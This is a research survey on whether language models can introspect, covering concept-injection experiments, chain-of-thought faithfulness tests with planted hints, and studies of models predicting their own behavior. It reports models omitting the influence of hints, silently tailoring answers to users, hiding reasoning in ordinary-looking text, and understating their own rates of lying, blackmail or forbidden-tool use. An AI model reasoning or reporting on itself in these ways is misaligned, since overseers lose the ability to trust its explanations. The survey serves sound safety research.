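Lindsey ran the main experiment on nine Claude models. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations on the last token before its reply. Subtracting the average activations for many other words left roughly what was specific to bread:

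v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about w") over other words w

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activity and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey started adding the pattern just before the words "Trial 1" and continued until the end of the model's reply. This worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers, at a strength (α) of 2 or 4.

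A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

A model with "bread" added to its internal activity tends to write about bread, so the timing of its report matters. After a few sentences, it could see in its own text that it keeps returning to bread and conclude that someone has tampered with it. That would be self-inference, and anyone reading the transcript could draw the same conclusion. But when a reply opens with "I notice what appears to be an injected thought", the model hasn't mentioned bread yet. The text up to that point is the same as in a trial without an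 injection, where the model says it detects nothing, so the difference must come from its internal activity.

Lindsey also tested whether the injection just makes the model more likely to talk about bread, with the claim to detect a thought serving only as a way to bring it up. In a new version of the prompt, the model was invited to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now bring up bread without claiming to detect a thought, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

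The model does much worse if nobody tells it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognize an injected concept in only two of the 50 replies.

### A general pull toward "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In small models, however, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection raised the score for "yes" both on the question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This general shift explained all of the apparent detection.

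Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At their best layers, Qwen reported detecting the injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, again with no false alarms. In control tests at one of the better settings, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. But at some layers, it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it said "yes" to any of the controls, so a bias toward answering "yes" explains only part of the result.

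*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* includes an experiment in which such a pull is much less useful to the model. The researchers gave three smaller models a list of ten labeled tokens and injected a concept into the model's activity on one of the tokens, or on none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no output of its own to read. On average, the three models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

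These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The models also named a position in 11% to 37% of trials in which nothing had been altered. Even so, a general tendency to say "yes" can't help a model identify which of ten tokens someone has altered.

### Strange text or altered activity?

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, the model's internal state is unusual in every trial with an injection and in no others. A model that detects only that something is odd would therefore do as well as one that detects a change to its activations.

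They added trials in which they injected nothing, but opened the prompt with a long series of lines such as "You are obsessed with apple" and "Everything is about apple". These lines push the model toward a concept through text alone. They first let five open-weight models choose between two answers, that someone had injected a thought or that nobody had. Three of the models reported an injection this often:

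| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Obsessive prompt, no injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

The other two, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, came closest to the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, but they also often mistook the obsessive prompt for an injection. Qwen2.5 72B was the only model that rarely made this mistake, but it also never detected a real injection.

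A model with only two options might choose "injection" because it is the closer to the truth, so Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. The models still could not reliably tell injection from prompt manipulation. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B responded to real injections by answering "injection" 40% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 38% of the time.

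This is strong evidence that these models' reports don't specifically track changes to their activations, but weaker evidence that they can't introspect at all. As Singh and colleagues point out, a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, much as a person can notice a tune in their head without knowing where they heard it. The obsessive lines were also in the prompt, so a model could have answered those trials correctly just by reading it. The models' failure to do so suggests that they handled the task badly in general.

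The choice of layer may matter too. Singh and colleagues used the settings at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. An injection so close to the input may affect the rest of the network much as text about the concept would. Lindsey's injections came much later in the network. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run this test on Claude's internal activity, so it remains unclear whether Opus 4.1 would pass.

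### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the content, they should often make near misses, such as "pastry" for "bread". Instead, their guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

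Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection mechanism carries little or no information about which concept was injected. They argue that a model names the concept correctly only because the injection makes it more likely to say that word. Two further experiments support this. In one, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", which improved naming more than detection at every layer. In the other, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Correct naming fell sharply, which suggests that it had depended on the injection continuing while the model wrote.

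A model can report injected concepts far more often than it can name them. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. It named the concept more often, in 8.7% of trials, when the researchers injected it without asking about injected thoughts. Gemma 3 27B instead named concepts more often when asked about its thoughts.

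Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a made-up explanation accompanies a real signal. Someone who asks a model about its goals needs to know the content of its internal state, which these models mostly seem to guess.

### What happens between the injection and the report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. They split the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of content. One group, which they call gates, pushes the model to answer "No" by default and tends to be most active when there is no injection.

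A much larger group of features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, responds to injected concepts. These features are mostly in the layers just after the injection. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to granite, and others respond more generally. Together they suppress the gates, which stops the default "No" and allows the model to report an injection.

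The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they reset the gates to their values from a trial without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected trial into an ordinary one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

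They also checked whether some concepts simply point in a direction that means "yes". If so, at most one of two opposite patterns should trigger detection. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them, then its opposite. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, so a single "yes" direction can't be the whole mechanism.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar split among attention heads. In each of its three models, 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. The researchers then combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one position with the second group's outputs from an injection at another. The models reported the second group's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the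 first group's in 3% to 5%.

These mechanisms are more selective than Singh and colleagues' example of a rule that fires whenever an internal state gets too large. The models could not find the right position from random patterns of the same size as the concepts. The concepts that models located best also differed from the rest more in how well the attention heads picked up the change than in how large the change was. But a model can detect a disturbed state selectively without representing it as its own, and neither study shows that the models represent it that way.

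### Where the ability comes from

Models can't have learned to detect injections by practicing, since nobody injects concepts during normal training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one. Macar and colleagues tracked when the ability appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The model could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones after fine-tuning on example answers, only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one.

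Post-training also seems to suppress a model's ability to detect its internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model may answer "no" because of its training even when it has information about an internal state, so that answer is weak evidence that the state is absent.

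Training can raise detection much further. Macar and colleagues trained a single fixed pattern that, when added to Gemma's activity, increased detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, with no false alarms. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 55 points. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the new concepts. Lindsey's 20% is therefore not an upper limit. But Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may give a model a new mechanism for the task, in which case the high scores wouldn't show what the model could do before.

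### Training a model to read its own neurons

A model could learn to give accurate reports without learning to read the state it reports. Tang, Kim and colleagues tested this on very simple states in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). In their main experiment, they fine-tuned small versions of Llama to report how active a particular neuron was on a particular token. They could set the neuron to any value and check whether the report depended on it.

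Ordinary fine-tuning produced accurate reports of the neuron's activity on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, many of the reports no longer matched it, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from correlated information. This is the causal bypassing that the LessWrong post warned about, and this setup was simple enough to test for it.

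Tang and colleagues then overwrote the neuron during training as well, and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. Training minimized

L = w · L(natural) + (1 − w) · L(overwritten) + β · L(drift)

The first two terms measure errors in reporting natural and overwritten values, and w balances them. The third term, weighted by β, penalizes changes to the model's ordinary predictions. The reports now followed the overwritten values much more closely, while their accuracy on natural values stayed the same or improved slightly. The advantage was larger on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali.

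The skill carried over to other positions in a text but not to neurons or layers that the model had not trained on. This is a serious obstacle to training a general ability to introspect from a few examples. It also raises a doubt about the adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained to reveal hidden behavior. Instead of relying on the cause of the behavior, an adapter could describe new models accurately by relying on something else that training changed at the same time.

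### Predicting and controlling ordinary activity

Li Ji-An and colleagues looked for introspection on natural states without training the model to report them. They recorded a model's activity as it read short sentences describing moral and immoral acts, and labeled each sentence 0 or 1 based on a measurement of that activity. After seeing labeled examples in a prompt, the model could label new sentences with accuracy well above chance. They took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

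Singh and colleagues showed that the task requires no such access. They gave a simple classifier only the numbers that the model looks up for each token before its layers do any processing. The classifier predicted the labels made by one of the two methods at least as well as the model did. For the other method, they made the labels depend on an arbitrary direction in the model's activity, unrelated to whether the act was moral. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

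They found the same weakness in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models received false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to predict a label for how strongly their internal activity favored the true or false answer. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" could match or beat the models. For example, when predicting how strongly Gemma 3 27B favored the true answer, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 48%.

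Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their internal activity when asked to imitate one of the labels. Again, a model could succeed by planning a sentence with the right meaning. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that rules this out. The test is modeled on experiments in which people in a brain scanner try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which brain activity controls its size.

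Aoki and colleagues told four open-weight models to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and to maximize the score they received after each repetition. The score secretly measured how positive the model's internal activity was in one condition and how negative it was in another, and it was random in a third. They ran similar tests for whether the activity indicated that a sentence was morally acceptable or true. Someone who saw only the conversation could not tell what the score measured, so reliably controlling it would require privileged access.

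In 45 of 120 comparisons, the model's activity or its own rating of the sentence differed significantly in the rewarded direction. But the effects were small (d below 0.5) and inconsistent, with 24 of 40 comparisons significant for positivity and only 8 of 40 for truth. In the middle layer, positivity rose over time even when the scores were random, which may explain some of the small effects. If activity becomes more positive anyway, scores rise for a model rewarded for positivity and fall for one rewarded for negativity. Those rising or falling scores could themselves affect how positive the activity is.

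Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that failing this test doesn't prove that models lack control, because it is hard to discover an unnamed target from 50 scores. Lindsey found that models can adjust their internal activity when the prompt names the target. When told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, they represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. But a model can follow that instruction without monitoring its activity.

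### From a planted word to a goal

Even perfect detection of injected words would not show that a model can report its goals. An injected word is a single strong pattern that is present while the model answers, but a goal may not be present in any single state. For example, a model might prefer sure payments over gambles because of how its weights process each gamble. When someone asks whether it is cautious, it has no gamble to process, so the preference may not be active unless the model works through a few hypothetical choices or already has a general representation of caution.

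The detection mechanism seems to respond to an injected word because the word is out of place. A goal acquired in training is part of how the model normally works, so an anomaly detector would not be expected to flag it, even if the goal were harmful. If a model reports nothing unusual, that gives no assurance about its goals.

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity without relying on its self-reports, which helps when the model can't or won't describe its own state. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) describes progress on tools that translate this activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A translation of what is active at one moment could also miss a goal that shows up only across many choices.

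## When a model gives its reasons, are they what caused the answer?

People who ask a model why it gave an answer usually want to know what caused the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't be the cause and can at best describe it correctly. A chain of thought written before the answer can be a cause, because the model reads it while answering. For example, a subtotal in the third line can affect the total in the tenth. But the answer may already have been determined before the model wrote any reasoning, in which case the reasoning only justifies it.

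### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To check an explanation given afterwards, a researcher needs to know how the model reached its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers found this out for Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing its internal activity as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used parallel paths, one of which estimated the total while another worked out its last digit exactly. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

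When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers internally. Nothing about that training would make the model's explanation match the method it actually uses.

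Claude's explanation of how it added was a generic self-description based on a shared theory of how people add. It was no better than an observer's guess, because anyone who has been to school would have said the same thing. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did much the same when they praised the knit of identical stockings.

Claude's explanation does justify its answer, since carrying the 1 gives 95. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, and a teacher might answer it by explaining how to do the sum. The example involves one small model from 2024, and Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. So the example shows that a model can be confidently wrong about its own method, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

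### The reason a model states and the reason that fits its choices

Tracing even a short prompt takes hours of work, so researchers have also estimated models' reasons from their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. The model gave its choice and then the attribute it said had mattered most, as in "A. Safety."

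Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is how many levels higher A is than B on attribute i, and βᵢ is how heavily the model weighs that attribute. The fitted reason is the attribute whose product βᵢ · dᵢ most favors the option the formula predicts. Suppose β₀ is zero and a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on adherence. The products are 1.5, −1.2 and 1.0, so the formula predicts A and the fitted reason is efficacy. If the model answers "A. Adherence", its stated reason doesn't match the fitted one, even though A leads by the most levels on adherence.

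On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, and the stated reason matched the fitted one 61.0% of the time. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, the fitted reason supports the option the model rejected, so a mismatch is almost certain. These errors could explain about half of the mismatches. But the chosen option is usually better on only one or two attributes, so a model that named one of those at random would still match the fitted reason roughly half the time.

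Some mismatches also occurred when the two most important attributes were close in importance. Freedman and Toni sorted the problems by how far the most important attribute was ahead of the next, this time using the choice the model actually made. The stated and fitted reasons disagreed 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest lead and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

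The best evidence comes from 314 cases where the stated and fitted reasons disagreed. Freedman and Toni removed one of the two attributes from the problem and asked the model again. Removing the fitted reason changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. The stated reasons were often relevant to the choice, but the fitted ones were more likely to have decided it.

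In fresh conversations, the researchers also asked each model to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The top-scoring attribute matched the fitted reason 61.3% of the time. Models therefore had no obvious advantage in explaining a choice they had just made. Freedman and Toni did not test whether a different model could guess the reason as well.

Three of the four models stated the fitted reason more often when they could reason before answering. The fourth, Ministral, did so less often, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model.

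### Planting a hint

Reasoning written beforehand is hard to check because a researcher rarely knows everything that affected the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues got around this in 2023 by planting an influence themselves. In this design, the researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning says so:

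acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all switched answers

Unlike a shopper choosing stockings, a model can answer the same question with and without the influence, and it has no memory of the other attempt. Some answers still change by chance. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put these at 1% to 5% of answers, compared with the 10% to 30% that typically changed because of a hint.

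Models of GPT-3.5's generation gave explanations that supported the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Chua and Evans tested whether this had changed in reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. They counted an acknowledgment only if the model described how the hint had affected its answer. Repeating the hint was not enough.

| Hint | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
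| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted into the model's own earlier turn | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The reasoning models acknowledged the influence of the first three hints much more often than the other models did, but still left it out most of the time. When a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", both kinds of model changed their answers and almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

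Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from what developers reward. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Training on human preferences can instead reward the whole response, and people may prefer a tidy argument to an admission that the model followed a professor's hint. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses, it preferred those that didn't mention the hint. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the graders that developers actually used.

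### Newer measurements

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. Young also scored the same reasoning with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

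| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

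The two methods' results differ most for the hint about the professor's view. A keyword search counts any mention of that view, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A model might mention the professor in its first line and then argue for the answer as if it had worked it out independently. These rates can therefore be compared across studies only if the hints and the judges are the same.

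By Claude's count, models were least likely to acknowledge the influence of their own supposed past answers. Chua and Evans also found low rates of acknowledgment for inserted answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to answers they believe they gave earlier, and the low acknowledgment rates suggest that their reasoning will often not mention this influence.

Models also tend to leave the hint out of the final answer, which may be all that a user reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A follow-up on the same models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of cases the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer,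 so some models may just have been brief.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use than a professor's opinion pasted above an exam question. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with signs of the user's leanings. These signs were either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. Some were plain summaries, while others were raw emails or browsing records from which the model had to infer the user's view. The researchers then checked whether the models stated in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer to the user.

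All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool or when they had to infer the user's view. The drop from user messages to tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the user's leaning from the same material, and each was right more than 80% of the time, so the models were not simply failing to recognize the user's view.

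A low rate matters less if a model rarely follows the user's view in the first place, so the researchers also calculated

silent tailoring = F · (1 − R)

where F is how often answers follow the user's view and R is how often the reasoning for those answers states the decision to tailor. If F is 0.5 and R is 0.6, a fifth of all answers follow the user's view without saying so. By this measure too, all 15 models did worse with tool outputs, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

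Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer helped very little, raising this rate by at most 1.9 percentage points, and by no detectable amount when the information came from a tool.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

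If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its reasoning is incomplete, but the rest of that reasoning may still be true and relevant. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. When Zaman and Srivastava let models reason at greater length, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

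They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. For example, a hint toward D might lead a model to write two points in favor of D, and those points might then lead it to answer D. The reasoning would be a real cause of the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model had looked for points in favor of D. That omission may not matter to someone checking a calculation, but the missing reason is the most important part for someone who wants to know whether a model favors its user.

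Testing whether a model mentions a planted hint covers only that influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model could mention every planted hint and still leave out other important influences, or write steps that play no part in producing the answer.

A more direct approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarizes, cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research that helps explain the variation. Written reasoning influenced the answer more on problems that required more computation and in models trained to reason. Larger models without that training tended not to rely on what they had written.

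Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can do only so much before it has to write something. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Changing one of those results can then change the answer, just as changing a digit partway through a long multiplication on paper would. But the written steps don't always produce the answer, as Anthropic found by tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning described. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

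Difficulty is only a partial safeguard. A model that has to write out its steps can still use words that don't mean what they appear to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid reasoning steps inside ordinary-looking text. A problem that requires written steps today may also be easy enough for next year's model to solve without them.

Questions about preferences and values rarely require written steps. A model can choose between two drugs in one word, so any reasoning it writes first may have no effect on the choice. A model's explanation of a preference therefore deserves less trust than the steps it writes for a long calculation, even if both come before the answer.

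### Asking a copy that doesn't know

One way to test a reason is to ask what the answer would have been without it. If a model approves a loan and reports that the applicant's gender played no part, this implies that the model would have given the same answer without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can work out what they would have answered without such information.

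They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters. Each had eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither, to show how the model decides when it doesn't know them. They measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes" over "no" and calculated how far it was from the answer to the ninth version. On this scale, a difference of 1.34 would move a model that was 50% likely to say yes to 79%.

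| What the researchers told the model | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking the models to imagine not knowing moved their answers much further from the ones they give when they really don't know. The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but partly by overcorrecting. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 slightly favored men. When asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favored women by almost three times as much. The distances probably exaggerate how many decisions changed, since a model can go from 95% to 99.9% certain of "yes", a difference of about 4 in log-odds,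 and still say yes.

In the last row, the rewritten scenario was in the same conversation as the original, so the models could still read the details they were supposed to disregard. People also have trouble disregarding what they know. Research on hindsight bias finds that people who know how something turned out can't accurately reconstruct what they would have expected beforehand.

Unlike a person, a model can check how it would answer without knowing someone's race or gender by asking an exact copy of itself that hasn't seen those details. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of themselves. The models used it in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. When they did, they usually removed explicit mentions of race and gender, but Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its questions.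 The researchers therefore supplied properly edited questions along with the copy's answers. Both models then mostly adopted those answers. This brought their decisions closer to the ones they made without knowing race or gender than any of the instructions had, and left no significant bias for or against any group.

This method replaces introspection with observation. To find out whether gender mattered, the model runs the decision without gender and checks the result. This requires no privileged access, since an outsider with the same model could do it too. Karvonen and colleagues found that models couldn't predict the effects of edits to a prompt any better than an outsider could, which is another reason to run the comparison instead of asking the model. A user can do this by opening a new conversation, leaving out the detail in question and asking again, preferably several times because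 answers vary.

Christian and Mazor applied the same method to 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as a disagreement with a roommate about cleaning. The copy read both sides without knowing which was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 79% of the time, but more often when the verdict favored the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen showed a similar tendency. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased toward the user. "Knowingly" may be too strong, since a model could treat the copy's verdict as one more opinion and still be swayed by the words "my side". But anyone who reads the exchange can see when the model overruled the copy, whereas an ordinary explanation might not mention the user's influence.

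Christian and Mazor expect the method to remain useful as models improve, because a more capable model also has a more complicated self to simulate. That is plausible but untested, and both models in their experiments are now old. The method also works only for influences that someone thinks to remove and can remove cleanly. If the user's writing style had influenced the verdict, hiding which side was the user's would not have revealed it.

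## Do a model's stated values tell us how that model will behave?

Unlike an explanation of a past answer, a statement such as "I would never deceive a user" is a claim about situations the model hasn't met, including some that nobody has tested. Developers would find such claims most useful for long tasks in which a model uses tools and deals with several people, because those tasks take the most resources to test. If the claim is informative, it should help someone predict the model's behavior better than they could without asking the model.

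### Nine tests of behavior

Blandfort and Pawar checked this with nine behavioral evaluations and twelve model versions. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with no reasoning and with a little reasoning. Among other things, the evaluations measured how often a model lies under pressure, uses a forbidden tool, breaks an airline's rules because a customer insists, or resorts to blackmail when someone threatens its goal.

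Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model drops a correct answer in that subject when a user insists on a different one. The model estimates its rate for each condition, and the researchers correlate the estimates with the measured rates. A high correlation means that the model can tell where it is more likely to misbehave. A model that gives the same estimate for every condition scores zero. These are the averages across models and evaluations:

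| Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
| --- | --- |
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from the same description, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact test items, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
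| Other models, shown the exact test items, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Giving the model more information improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. The general question scored slightly higher than the personal one (0.28 against 0.24). This difference could be due to chance, but it makes a real advantage for the personal question unlikely.

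The last two rows have caveats. Other models' answers may predict well partly because Blandfort and Pawar averaged them, which cancels out individual errors. Other models' measured behavior is available only for situations already tested, so it can't replace asking about a new situation. But it shows how much of a model's behavior can be predicted without asking that model.

A fairer test compares each model's predictions about itself with every model's behavior. Suppose model A gives in to users mostly on law questions and model B mostly on physics questions. If the predictions come from self-knowledge, A's should match A's behavior and not B's. If both models draw on the same general idea of AI assistants, their predictions should match A's and B's behavior about equally well. The predictions correlated 0.27 with the predicting model's own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior.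 In a preliminary analysis of factual knowledge, every other model predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did (0.29 to 0.50, against 0.07).

### A flattering shift

Models give different answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the test items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models working from a description put themselves 7 points above AI agents in general, so they aren't just in the habit of giving low numbers for themselves.

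The measured rates contradict the models' belief that they are better than average. Across all nine evaluations, the models' estimates about themselves from a description were 19 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 7 points too low.

The wording of the question may explain part of the shift. Blandfort and Pawar read the answers that changed most and found that models asked "would you" tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give an estimate of exactly zero, whereas models asked about AI assistants in general tended to estimate how often something happens. A person asked how often they would lie in a job interview might also answer "I wouldn't" and mean it as a resolution.

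Models denied more strongly that they would behave badly when the bad behavior was described more explicitly. One test used an exam that shows how many points each option is worth and gives the most points to an answer the model believes is wrong. Given a vague description of the behavior, a small Gemini model estimated that it would choose that answer 75% of the time. When the description said that the behavior was picking a wrong answer for points, the estimate fell to zero.

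This raises the possibility that models know how they behave and hide it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. They gave the model a list of behaviors and asked only how many of them it would do. Some lists included the sensitive behavior and others didn't, so the difference between the average counts gave an estimate for that behavior without the model having to single it out. In the six smaller models, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior. Asking in slang, and adding that models do this all the time, got useful answers about forbidden tools from Llama 4 Maverick (a correlation of 0.47) but not from the other models they tried. Reticence therefore explains some denials, but removing it doesn't generally reveal accurate self-knowledge.

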